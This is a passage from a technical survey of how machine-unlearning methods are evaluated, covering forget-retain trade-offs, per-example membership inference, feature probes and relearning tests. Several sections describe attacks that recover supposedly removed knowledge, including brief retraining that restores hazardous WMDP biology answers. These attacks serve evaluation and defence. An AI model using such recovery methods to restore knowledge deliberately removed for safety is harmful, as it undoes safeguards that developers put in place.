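| A, step 200 | 70 | 22 | 48 | 3.2 |
| B, step 150 | 50 | 8.5 | 41.5 | 5.9 |
| B, step 200 | 55 | 9 | 46 | 6.1 |

A at step 200 has the largest difference, even though it has overshot the target by 15 points and lost almost a third of its retention. Capping the gain at the 55 points needed to reach the target fixes this, and B at step 200 then scores highest, with 46. But the difference still gives a point of forgetting and a point of retention equal weight. If a lost point of retention counts four times as much, A at step 100 scores highest, even though it is 15 points short of the target. Someone has to choose this weighting, and readers can't see the choice from a single score.

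The ratio is highest for A at step 50, when A has hardly begun to forget. It is also unstable when the retention loss is small. If A's retention were measured as 69.5 instead of 69, the ratio would double to 40. At 70.5 it would be −40, because retention would seem to have improved. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 69 per cent has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance alone could produce any of these values. Adding a small constant to the loss prevents division by zero, but the ranking of methods with small losses then depends on the constant.

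### Why forgetting costs retention

A small training step shows where the cost comes from. Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the prediction loss on the forget set and the retain set. Gradient ascent changes the weights by $\eta g_f$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To a first approximation, the forget loss rises by $\eta \|g_f\|^2$ and the retain loss by $\eta\, g_f \cdot g_r$. The cost of each unit of forgetting is therefore

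$$\frac{g_f \cdot g_r}{\|g_f\|^2}$$

If the gradients of the forget loss and the retain loss are at right angles, a forgetting step doesn't raise the retain loss. If they have the same length and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3, each unit of forgetting raises the retain loss by 0.3. The gradients overlap when the knowledge to be forgotten and the knowledge to be kept use the same weights. Training with a retain loss can then preserve more knowledge only by reducing how much the model forgets.

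Some of the overlap is plain language. In the sentence "His father was a florist", only the last word is private, but most methods also push down "was" and "a". Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, define the *retain conflict* of a single token $i$ as

$$\kappa_i = \min_\theta \left[ R(\theta) - R^* + \ell_i(\theta) - \ell_{\min} \right]$$

where $R$ is the retain loss, $R^*$ its lowest possible value, $\ell_i$ the forget loss on that token and $\ell_{\min}$ the lowest value a forget loss can take. This is the smallest total shortfall that any set of weights can achieve on the two aims. "Florist" should have a low conflict, because a model can lose it and still write well. "Was" should have a high one. Calculating $\kappa_i$ exactly would take a separate optimization for every token, so Yüce and colleagues train a simple scorer to choose tokens while the model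 unlearns. They report better forget-retain trade-offs than with methods that treat all tokens alike.

Removing only the private words doesn't help if the model represents a forgotten fact together with a retained one. Shkabrii and colleagues tested this with 1,024 invented people, each with an occupation and a university major, paired so that neither fact helped predict the other. The model had to forget the occupations of 256 people and keep their majors. RMU reduced accuracy on occupations to near chance, but accuracy on majors also fell from 99 to 19 per cent. PINT kept accuracy on majors at 97 per cent. RMU pushes everything about a forgotten person towards one fixed direction, so later layers can no longer tell these people apart. PINT's result shows that the two facts were separable, so the damage in this case came from RMU.

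Forget-specific information can also be faint. Zehavi and colleagues compared activations on background text and forget text from TOFU in one layer of a Qwen model. They first removed the background directions from the forget text's activations. The three strongest directions in the background text had about 329 times the energy (the spread of the activations) of the three strongest that remained in the forget text. A tool that looks for the largest patterns will therefore mostly find style and format, which the retained authors share.

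How closely facts are tied together depends partly on the training text. Wu and colleagues wrote short biographies that mixed several facts about an invented person and trained models on them. They then tried to remove 100 facts scattered across the biographies. Norm-AUC was between 0.45 and 0.61, so retained facts often disappeared about as fast as forgotten ones. When the forget set instead covered everything about 12 people, Norm-AUC rose in all 18 tests, by 0.02 to 0.13. It also rose, by 0.09 to 0.14, when they kept the scattered forget set but gave each fact its own sentence within the biography. Neither of their unlearning methods uses a retain loss; a retain loss might have reduced the damage from mixed text.

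*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* traces the overlap to the length of training. *Grokking* is a late jump in a network's accuracy on new examples, long after it has memorised the training data. The study applied unlearning to image classifiers taken from before and after this jump. In the grokked classifiers, the forget and retain gradients were less aligned, and unlearning did less harm to performance on other images. When SCRUB was applied to a small convolutional network, the final accuracy on the forget set was 3.7 per cent for the grokked version and 25.1 per cent for the earlier one.

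The study counts that as an improvement, but the forget set held only 15 per cent of the images in two classes, so 3.7 per cent is probably a large overshoot. In at least one comparison, the grokked model's test accuracy was seven points higher before unlearning. Dividing by each model's own starting score, as Norm-AUC does, would separate this initial advantage from any gain in selectivity.

### Adding resistance to recovery

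Making forgetting withstand attempts to recover the knowledge is a third aim, which can conflict with retention or forgetting. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that scores all three. It covers six unlearning methods and three language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. Besides direct questions and ordinary chains of facts, it includes questions that the model must answer by elimination, by working back from a false conclusion, or by recognising that two names refer to the same person.

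The benchmark has three scores:

- *Forget quality* is 1 minus the unlearned model's accuracy divided by the original's. It has nothing to do with the TOFU p-value of the same name.
- *Robustness* is 1 minus the highest share of forgotten answers that any of three recovery methods brought back. These methods sample several answers, repeat key words from the question, or store the weights with less precision.
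- *Reasoning* is accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, as a share of the original model's.

PALU, a method that evens out the model's probabilities for the opening words of sensitive answers, produced the best forgetting of the Wikidata facts in Llama-3.1-8B. Qian and colleagues report 93.0 per cent forget quality and 87.1 per cent robustness for PALU, but the model's reasoning fell to 49.9 per cent of the original's. RMU kept 99.2 per cent of the reasoning, but one recovery method brought back 76.3 per cent of what the model had forgotten.

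The robustness figure agrees with the paper's detailed results, where the most successful attack on PALU recovered 12.9 per cent. The forget quality of 93.0 is harder to reconcile with the table by question type, which gives PALU between −26.0 and 80.6 for the same model, because no average of those values can be 93.0. The table doesn't name its data set, so it may describe the books. Negative values mean accuracy rose after unlearning. Another method scored −54.8 on one question type, which is possible only if the original model answered fewer than 65 per cent of those questions correctly.

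Qian and colleagues conclude that no current method does well on all three scores, which they call an "impossible triangle". Their results are consistent with that, but they report each method at only one setting per model, chosen so that it forgets meaningfully without ruining the model. At a lower strength, PALU might preserve most of the model's reasoning and still resist recovery, and at a higher strength, RMU might be harder to reverse. Plotting each method's results across a range of strengths would show how much reasoning the model loses for each gain in robustness.

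## Looking for residual knowledge inside the model and around forgotten examples

A forget-retain curve can miss *residual knowledge*, which is information about the forget set beyond what a retrained model would have. The curve's forget scores are usually averages over the whole forget set, and a model can match a retrained model on such an average while still holding this information. An evaluator can look for it without changing the model's weights, using tests that need only the model's outputs or tests that need access to its internal layers.

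### Testing one forgotten example at a time

Evaluators usually report membership inference as one accuracy figure for the whole forget set. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 forgotten photographs and 1,000 that the model never saw. Unlearning has worked on 950 of the forgotten photographs, but the model is still so confident about the other 50 that the attacker recognises them all. If the attacker guesses at random on the remaining 1,950, the overall accuracy is 51.25 per cent, which looks harmless even though the people in those 50 photographs have no protection.

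A more revealing figure is the share of forgotten examples that an attack catches when it wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the unseen ones. Random guessing would catch 1 per cent. In this example, the attack catches 6 per cent of the forgotten examples, made up of the 50 photographs and about 10 others caught by luck.

The right cut-off also differs from one example to the next. A model that never saw a typical photograph of a cat might label it correctly with 95 per cent confidence, but give only 30 per cent to a strange one. If an unlearned model has 90 per cent confidence in both, that is unremarkable for the typical photograph and a giveaway for the strange one. A per-example attack therefore sets a separate standard for each photograph. The attacker trains *shadow models* with the same methods as the real model. Some of them learn the photograph and then unlearn it, and others never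 see it. The attacker then calculates

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(s \mid x \text{ learned and unlearned})}{p(s \mid x \text{ never seen})}$$

where $s$ is the real model's output for photograph $x$, and the two probabilities come from the shadow models' outputs. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the photograph was once in the training data.

Hayes and colleagues brought this approach to unlearning in 2024 with the U-LiRA attack, and found existing methods more vulnerable to it than earlier tests had suggested. Their attack still drew its targets at random. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a small random sample tends to contain mostly safe examples, so it understates the risk to the vulnerable ones. In the paper's framework, RULI, the attacker chooses the targets. Against unlearning based on gradient ascent,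 RULI caught at least 20 per cent of the targeted images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of unseen ones. The detection rate reached 54 per cent for short word sequences that a small language model had unlearned.

These are worst-case figures for examples chosen because they are hard to forget, so they don't estimate how much of an ordinary forget set leaks. The attacker also has to know how the developer trained and unlearned the model, and have the computing power to imitate both steps many times. But the attacker needs only the unlearned model's outputs, not access to the original model.

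Naderloui and colleagues also separate two questions that evaluators often treat as one. Their *privacy* attack tests whether a forgotten example can be distinguished from one the model never saw. Their *efficacy* attack tests whether the unlearned model's output for an example can be distinguished from a retrained model's. The efficacy attack can catch the failure that U-LiRA misses, in which unlearning damages the model's outputs for both forgotten and unseen examples. By this measure, most of the approximate methods they tested fell far short of retraining.

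### Slightly altered copies

Even a per-example attack may test only the exact photograph the model was supposed to forget. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who withdraws from a system that takes payment by face or palm recognition. The unlearned model might reject the person's original image but accept a slightly altered copy that a retrained model would reject.

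Their measure of residual knowledge compares how often the two models recognise such copies:

$$r_\tau(x) = \frac{\Pr[m(x') = y]}{\Pr[a(x') = y]}$$

Here $m$ is the unlearned model, $a$ is the retrained model, $y$ is the correct label and $x'$ is a random copy of $x$. The value of $\tau$ sets how far the copies may differ from the original image. A ratio above 1 means the unlearned model recognises more of the copies than the retrained model does.

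In an invented example, an evaluator makes 100 noisy copies of a forgotten photograph of an aeroplane. The unlearned model recognises 90 and the retrained model 60, so the ratio is 1.5. For a second photograph, the unlearned model recognises 40 copies and the retrained model 80, so the ratio is 0.5. The average ratio is 1, although unlearning removed too little about the first photograph and too much about the second. Even for a single photograph, a ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee agreement, because the two models may recognise different copies.

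Hsu and colleagues offer a proof that some disagreement is inevitable, but the experiments are much better evidence. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every point lies close to any region that fills half the space, so a small change to an image can move it into a region where the models disagree. However, the theorem assumes that the models already disagree on at least half of all possible inputs. The probability it guarantees is also at most $2\delta/(1-e^{-\varepsilon})$, where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ come from the formal definition of approximate unlearning. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, this is about 0.003 per cent.

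In the main experiment, an image classifier had to forget 2,000 of the 4,000 aeroplane photographs in its CIFAR-10 training data. The retrained model still recognised about 90 per cent of the forgotten photographs. Hsu and colleagues made 100 copies of each forgotten photograph and added random noise that a person would hardly notice, at levels of up to about 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

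As expected, the original model's ratio stayed above 1 throughout. Fine-tuning on the retain set left the ratio almost as high. Gradient ascent gave a ratio below 1 even without noise, and the resulting model overshot by a large margin, recognising only 39 per cent of the forgotten photographs.

One method, which fine-tunes on the retain set while adding random noise to every update, recognised about half of the copies at a noise level of 0.013, while the retrained model recognised 85 per cent. On average, then, this method had forgotten far too much. Yet the ratio was still above 1 for about 170 individual photographs, or 8.5 per cent of the forget set.

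That figure probably leaves out the clearest cases, because the ratio requires division by zero when the retrained model recognises none of the copies. Without noise, the retrained model mislabelled 10.2 per cent of the forgotten photographs, noisy fine-tuning mislabelled 13.6 per cent, and the two models disagreed on 18.4 per cent. So at least 4.8 per cent of the forgotten photographs must have been labelled correctly by noisy fine-tuning and wrongly by the retrained model, yet the study lists none with a ratio above 1 without noise. Subtracting one recognition rate from the other, instead of dividing, would avoid the problem.

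Part of the 8.5 per cent may also be due to the random seed, which would give some photographs ratios above 1 even between two retrained models. Hsu and colleagues compare the retrained model with itself, so its value is exactly 1. Comparing the retrained model with a second one would show how many high ratios to expect by chance.

### Training the model to fail on the copies

To remove this kind of residual knowledge, Hsu and colleagues propose a method called RURK, which includes altered copies of the forgotten examples in the unlearning run. It minimises

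$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x \in F} \ell(\theta; x', y)$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction loss on an altered copy $x'$ of a forget example, and $\lambda$ sets how hard the method pushes that loss up. Without any alteration, this is the familiar gradient-difference objective. One copy per forgotten photograph was enough in the experiments, so RURK needs about as much computation as other gradient-based methods.

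RURK did well on the usual scores. Its distance from the retrained model, averaged over retain accuracy, forget accuracy, test accuracy and membership inference, was 2.65 percentage points. NegGrad+, a version of gradient difference, came almost as close, at 2.71. RURK also kept the residual-knowledge ratio near 1 for very small amounts of noise and below 1 for larger amounts.

The drawback appears when the evaluator compares individual labels with those of the retrained model. The next table gives percentages for the CIFAR-10 forget set. "Disagreement" is the share of images that a model labels differently from the retrained model.

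| Model | Recognised, no noise | Recognised, noise 0.031 | Disagreement, no noise | Disagreement, noise 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 83 | 10 | 26 |
| Retrained model | 90 | 73 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 86 | 9 | 18 | 80 |
| RURK | 89 | 38 | 15 | 53 |

RURK disagrees with the retrained model more than the original model does at all 11 noise levels in the study. It lowers the ratio by making the model unusually bad at recognising noisy copies. The person who has left the payment system has no reason to mind this, but for an ordinary deletion request, such poor recognition could itself reveal that the photographs were forgotten.

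RURK's objective has no target that would prevent this. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that, without a retrained model, they can only push the ratio below 1, not hold it at 1. The size of the alterations also matters. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 training images, increasing the noise used in unlearning from 0.03 to 0.10 lowered test accuracy from 93.8 to 87.8 per cent and raised the error on the forget set from 5.7 to 29.7 per cent. The retrained model's error on the forget set was 8.3 per cent.

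### What the features still separate

An evaluator with access to the model's internal layers can check whether the model still represents the forgotten data, even if its answers no longer reveal them. In an image classifier, the earlier layers turn each image into a list of numbers called its *features*. The last layer combines these numbers into a score for each class, using a different set of weights for each. Unlearning can make the model stop choosing a class by changing either the earlier layers or the last one.

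A *linear probe* tests the model's features separately from its original last layer. The evaluator freezes the earlier layers and replaces the last layer with a new one trained on both the retain set and the forget set. If the new layer correctly classifies unseen images of the forgotten class, the features still separate that class from the others. Unlike relearning tests that train the unlearned model itself further, a linear probe can't change the features.

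The *nearest-class-centre* test doesn't even need a new layer. The evaluator averages the features of each class, and assigns a new image to the class with the closest average:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\min_k \|\phi(x) - \mu_k\|$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the image's list of features and $\mu_k$ is the average for class $k$.

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to models that had unlearned whole classes. One method trains the model on random labels for the forget set. After the model had unlearned one CIFAR-10 class this way, it recognised none of the new images of that class. But a linear probe recognised 92.5 per cent of them, close to the 94.0 per cent for the original model, and the nearest-class-centre test recognised 80 per cent. During the run, output accuracy fell to nearly zero within the first few steps while both feature scores stayed high, so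 an erasure trajectory based only on outputs would have shown almost instant forgetting.

The last layer explains this. When a classifier is trained until it makes almost no errors on its training data, the features of each class tend to cluster tightly around their average, and the last layer's weights for that class point in the same direction as the average. Gao and colleagues proved that, if the features stay fixed in this arrangement, gradient-ascent unlearning turns the forgotten class's weights in the opposite direction. Those weights then match the class's own images as poorly as possible, so the model never chooses that class. In real unlearned models, they measured a similar misalignment for the forgotten class, while the weights for retained classes stayed close to their averages.

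To confirm that this is enough to produce good scores, they froze every layer except the last and then ran unlearning. On CIFAR-10, NegGrad+ reduced accuracy on one forgotten class to zero whether it updated the whole model or only the last layer. Retain accuracy was 92.9 per cent with the whole model updated and 93.1 per cent with only the last layer updated. The last-layer version has the same features as the original model, so forget and retain accuracy can't distinguish real removal from a change to the last layer.

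### Features learned from other classes

However, a high probe score doesn't prove that the model retains knowledge of the forgotten class. The evaluator trains the probe on labelled images of that class, and features learned from other classes may be good enough to separate it. For example, a network trained on cars but not lorries still learns features for wheels and windows, which the probe can use to identify lorries.

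The test therefore needs a retrained model as a control, and Gao and colleagues included one. The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of linear probes on new images of the forgotten classes. SalUn is a version of the random-label method that updates only the weights that matter most to the forget set. All four unlearning methods had reduced the model's own accuracy on these classes to below 6 per cent.

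| Classes removed | Original | Retrained | NegGrad+ | Random labels | SalUn | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 94.0 | 77.4 | 67.1 | 92.5 | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 | 94.0 | 67.3 | 73.9 | 90.3 | 89.6 | 78.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 | 75.0 | 85.2 | 67.2 | 79.0 | 77.8 | 72.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 | 75.9 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 72.1 | 72.7 | 66.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1 | 60.8 | 46.4 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 55.6 | 56.0 |
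| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 | 66.1 | 30.4 | 54.7 | 57.8 | 56.5 | 56.9 |

On CIFAR-100 with one class removed, the retrained model has a higher probe accuracy than every unlearned model, and even than the original model. So a probe accuracy of 79 per cent after unlearning is not evidence of residual knowledge here, even though the output accuracy is zero.

In 18 of the 24 comparisons, though, the unlearned model scores above the retrained one. The gap is widest when 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes are removed: the unlearned models score 55 to 58 per cent and the retrained model scores 30. With many classes missing from its training data, the retrained model probably learns fewer features that help it recognise them, so it scores lower, while the unlearned models still have features they learned from the forgotten images. An evaluator who wants a sensitive probe test would therefore do better to remove a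 group of related classes than a single one.

The two feature tests don't always agree. For the single CIFAR-100 class, the retrained model scored 70.4 per cent on the nearest-class-centre test and the random-label model scored 87.2, which suggests residual knowledge where the linear probe did not. A score below the retrained model's doesn't show that the information is gone, because the features may be damaged more generally, or the information may be in earlier layers or in a form that a linear probe can't use.

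Gao and colleagues also tried to remove the information from the features. They forced the last layer's weights to equal the class averages, so unlearning could no longer work by turning the weights around. They combined this with UNSIR, which damages the forgotten class with specially designed noise and then repairs the model on the retain set. The probe score for one CIFAR-10 class fell to 31 per cent, while retain accuracy was 91.8 per cent, about two points below the original.

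They count a probe score below the retrained model's 77 per cent as an improvement. That makes sense for a developer who wants the capability gone, but for a deletion request it is another kind of overshoot. The technique also made some methods forget much less. When it was applied to the random-label method, the model still recognised 81 per cent of the images it was supposed to forget, and its probe score was 86 per cent, higher than the retrained model's.

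### Comparing whole layers

A probe asks whether the features separate one class. An evaluator can also compare all the features of an unlearned model with those of a retrained one. The difficulty is that two networks can represent the same information with their features in a different order or rotated. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) gets round this by comparing relationships between images. For each model, the evaluator makes a table of how similar the features of every pair of images are, and adjusts it so that each row and column averages zero. Then

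$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L \rangle}{\|K\|\,\|L\|}$$

where $K$ and $L$ are the two tables, $\langle K, L \rangle$ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and $\|K\|$ is the square root of $\langle K, K \rangle$. A value of 1 means that the two models see the same pattern of similarities between images.

Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, used CKA on a larger problem than most unlearning studies attempt. They removed 100 randomly chosen classes from a model trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and retrained a model on the other 900 for comparison. Several unlearned models had accuracies close to the retrained model's, but the features of every unlearned model were more similar to the original model's than to the retrained model's. Some methods, including gradient ascent and SalUn, produced features with low similarity to both models', and plots of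 these features show the forgotten classes scattered among the others.

This comparison includes the right control, but some of the unlearned model's extra similarity to the original is unavoidable because it starts from the original's weights, while a retrained model starts from random ones. The CKA between two retrained models would be a fairer target. If that were 0.90, an unlearned model with a CKA of 0.89 to a retrained model would be about as close as anyone could expect, even if its CKA to the original were 0.95.

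Kim and colleagues also point out that forgetting randomly chosen classes is an easy test, because the other 900 may include similar classes that support the same features. They propose unlearning classes that resemble those in a second image collection, then testing how well the model's features work on that collection. If unlearning removed the relevant features, performance on that collection should fall to the retrained model's level.

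Neither CKA nor a probe says anything about one person's record. Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, designed measures that start from single records, and tested them mainly on small networks trained on ten tabular data sets, such as medical and credit records. Their first measure, $M_2$, again uses a retrained model. Let $s(x)$ be the cosine similarity between the features that the unlearned and retrained models give to record $x$. Then

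$$M_2 = \text{mean of } s(x) \text{ over the forget set} - \text{median of } s(x) \text{ over the retain set}$$

A negative value of $M_2$ is supposed to mean that unlearning has left the forgotten records further from their proper place than the retained ones. Gradient ascent, NegGrad+, fine-tuning and SCRUB all passed a simple membership-inference test on average, but $M_2$ was negative for all four at each of three forget-set sizes, and significantly so in 10 of the 12 cases. The values were tiny, between −0.0008 and −0.0047, and no two methods differed significantly after correction for multiple tests. Cosma and Finke conclude that the problem lies in the task and not in any one algorithm. The results are consistent with that conclusion, but they could also mean that $M_2$ has little power to rank methods.

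Using the mean for one set and the median for the other may account for much of the effect. If both sets had the same five similarities, 0.99 four times and 0.94 once, the mean would be 0.98 and the median 0.99, so $M_2$ would be −0.01 even though the sets are identical. When Cosma and Finke used the mean for both sets, five of the 12 values turned positive. Only three were significant, compared with all 12 on the same test when they used the median.

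They did compare retrained models with each other, a useful check, and found $M_2$ values centred near zero. However, those pairs had different random seeds, and $M_2$ relies on models with the same seed because cosine similarity changes when one model's features are rotated. The measure also depends on how the models were trained. Under the usual small-batch training, $M_2$ became positive for three of the four methods.

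Their second measure, $M_4$, needs no retrained model. For each forgotten record, the evaluator measures the distance between its features and those of the nearest retained record. $M_4$ is the share of retained records whose own nearest neighbour is at least as far away, averaged over the forget set. A forgotten record about as close to its nearest neighbour as a typical retained record is should score about 0.5, and Cosma and Finke treat higher values as a sign of memorisation. But on the tabular data, unlearned and retrained models had similar scores within each data set, so values of about 0.60 on a breast-cancer data set reflected how the records were arranged rather than a failure to forget them.

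A score of 0.5 is no more conclusive. On CIFAR-10, $M_4$ was about 0.50 for an original model before any unlearning, and Cosma and Finke take this as a sign that there was little memorisation to remove. But in Hsu and colleagues' experiments with the same type of network, the original model recognised every forgotten photograph, while the retrained model missed about one in ten.

The highest scores came from a network trained to classify faces by gender. Cosma and Finke put all the photographs of a few of the 158 people in the data into the forget set. At the smallest forget-set size, $M_4$ was 0.94 before unlearning, and after gradient ascent or fine-tuning it stayed between 0.70 and 0.91 across the three sizes. They interpret this as memory of individual identities. That may be right, but some faces could lie unusually close to other people's even in a model that had never seen them. Telling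 the two explanations apart would require the scores of a model retrained without those people.

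## Testing whether forgotten knowledge returns

Unlike probes and output tests, a *relearning test* changes the unlearned model's weights. The evaluator briefly retrains the model and records how quickly the forgotten knowledge returns. Plotting forget accuracy against retraining steps gives a second trajectory.

A rising curve proves little by itself, because training can teach a model things it never knew. The evaluator therefore gives the same training to a control, a model that never had the knowledge. If $u(t)$ is the unlearned model's forget accuracy after $t$ steps and $c(t)$ is the control's, the evidence of residual knowledge is the gap

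$$u(t) - c(t)$$

Suppose both models start at 25 per cent, and after 50 training steps the unlearned model reaches 60 per cent and the control reaches 35. The control gained 10 points from the training, so the other 25 points of the unlearned model's 35-point gain probably come from knowledge it still had.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used this test to show that matching a model's outputs doesn't guarantee that knowledge has been removed. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs until the two nearly matched on both Korean and English text. They gave a third model, with random starting weights, the same imitation training. When all three trained on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much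 faster than the other two.

A badly chosen learning rate can make any model look resistant to relearning, so Lee and colleagues repeated each test at several learning rates and used the highest score at each step.

Slow relearning doesn't prove removal either. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a network learned an artificial grammar with several levels of rules, then lost some of them during fine-tuning. After brief fine-tuning, it relearned the higher-level rules much faster than a network with random weights learned them, but this advantage disappeared after longer fine-tuning. The bottom-level rules always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, because training first had to undo their suppression. Strong suppression can therefore make an unlearned model relearn more slowly than its control, whether or not any knowledge remains.

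### Training on some facts and testing on others

Retraining an unlearned model on the forget set itself teaches it the answers to the test. In *BLADE* (2026), one epoch on the TOFU forget set, which describes invented authors, worsened the results of two strong unlearning methods, but a model that had never seen those authors would also have learned something from that epoch. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) adds the necessary control, a model trained without the forget set. Models unlearned with the paper's method, DareU, relearned the invented authors more slowly than models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, but still faster than the control learned them.

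In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoid teaching the model the answers by splitting the forgotten facts into two groups, T and V. They retrain the model on T and test it only on V. The facts must be independent, so that learning T doesn't help the model infer V. For example, knowing the year of a treaty doesn't help with the year of an unrelated flood. If unlearning has taught the model to avoid answering questions of this type, retraining on T can undo that and bring back V as well. If the facts in V are gone, retraining on T can't restore them.

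Their definition of complete removal is

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer, $U(\theta)$ is the unlearned model's weights and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If an event had taken place in 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights should not be predictably different.

Deeb and Roger applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B. They set the strength so that retain accuracy fell by at most 5 per cent of its original value. The forget sets covered the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU subjects, and WMDP questions with little overlap. In each test they retrained on 628 questions and tested on another 157. They also unlearned from plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. Their *recovery rate* is

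$$\frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining}}{\text{original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining}}$$

It was at least 88 per cent for every method on these three forget sets. The methods date from 2024, but the result showed that models could pass the usual tests while keeping most of the knowledge.

The result was different for invented birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35 per cent for the other two methods. A rate below 35 per cent is close to no recovery, because the ratio includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 95 per cent, a model that guessed among four options would have a recovery rate of 26 per cent. A control that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2 per cent accuracy, and choosing the best of several learning rates and epochs could explain much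 of the difference from the 25 per cent expected by chance.

Benchmarks such as TOFU, which also teach invented facts by fine-tuning, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining. But this evidence comes from one data set, and an earlier version of it, in which some names had two birthdays, gave the opposite result.

Deeb and Roger also checked that the test could find knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half. Forget accuracy fell to 35 per cent, and retraining on T brought it back to 83 per cent. The test could still miss facts that are each hidden in a different part of the network, because uncovering one would not uncover the next.

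### What the retraining data have to contain

Forgotten knowledge can return after training on very little data. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4 to 29.9 per cent. Training on five examples from the retain set then raised it to 62.4 per cent. Five such examples can't have taught the model the answers to more than a thousand questions.

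Results with unrelated data vary. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that a few samples from the forget set, or closely related to it, fully restored the knowledge, but irrelevant samples did not. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that sentence form matters more than topic. Sentences with the same structure as the forgotten text but different names restored the facts, while text about the same names in another format did not. Feng and colleagues found that recovery tended to need fewer samples when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data. An evaluator who tries only one type of text may wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone.

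Training on questions of similar form can also improve the accuracy of a model that never had the knowledge. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly, which they attribute to patterns shared across the questions. The set has ten questions per author, so some of the gain could also come from facts about the same authors, unless the split kept authors apart. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) requires that relearning data give no direct information about the test questions. This rule would not exclude shared patterns, but a control would reveal their effect.

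Comparisons between methods also need similar starting points. If one model rises from 50 to 70 per cent and another from 25 to 60, the second has the larger gain but still ends with the lower score. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) deals with this by saving a checkpoint from every epoch of the unlearning run, applying Deeb and Roger's test to each, and comparing those with nearly equal forget accuracy. Its proposed method still had the lower accuracy after retraining.

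### When a higher score is not recovery

A 2026 experiment retrained six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems. The original model scored 73.2 per cent on WMDP biology. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the mathematics training. ILU is added to RMU or NPO, and IDK-AP trains the model to say that it doesn't know.

| Method | WMDP biology, before | WMDP biology, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
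|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0 | 57.8 | 65.3 | 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 | 40.4 | 47.3 | 41.1 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 | 54.1 | 24.9 | 54.7 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 | 44.3 | 54.7 | 57.1 |

The researcher counted increases for five of the six methods, but the WMDP scores rose for all six. RMU is the clearest case because the model regained almost all of its biology score while its MMLU score fell slightly.

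The gradient difference result shows why a relearning test needs a control for general ability. The unlearned model had collapsed to chance on MMLU, and training on mathematics problems repaired it. Its biology score rose 28 points, but its score on everything else rose 30, so the gain isn't evidence that gradient difference had hidden biology in particular. However, the problems contained no biology, so whatever the repaired model knew about the subject must already have been in its weights.

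A model can also seem to resist relearning because its general behaviour has collapsed. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 checkpoints of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much accuracy they regained on WMDP. The RMU model regained 27 points. Collapsed models regained little because the short retraining was not enough to make them work again.

Even when WMDP accuracy rises and MMLU accuracy stays steady, some of the gain may be false positives, because a small change in the probabilities of the answer letters can turn a wrong multiple-choice answer into the right one. The NPO-ILU model still wrote incoherent text after its score had risen by 17 points.

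The researcher checked how often this happened by reading the models' explanations for answers that had changed after a different intervention, which removed one direction from the models' internal activations. The explanation supported the correct answer in 40 per cent of cases for RMU and 47 per cent for ILU-RMU. In the other cases, it contradicted the answer, didn't support it or made no sense. A smaller check after the mathematics training found a similar pattern.

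But even on questions these models had answered correctly all along, only 60 to 63 per cent of their explanations supported the answer. The excess of false positives is therefore smaller than it looks from the 40 to 47 per cent alone. The samples were small, so these percentages are rough.

### Recovering a class without its images

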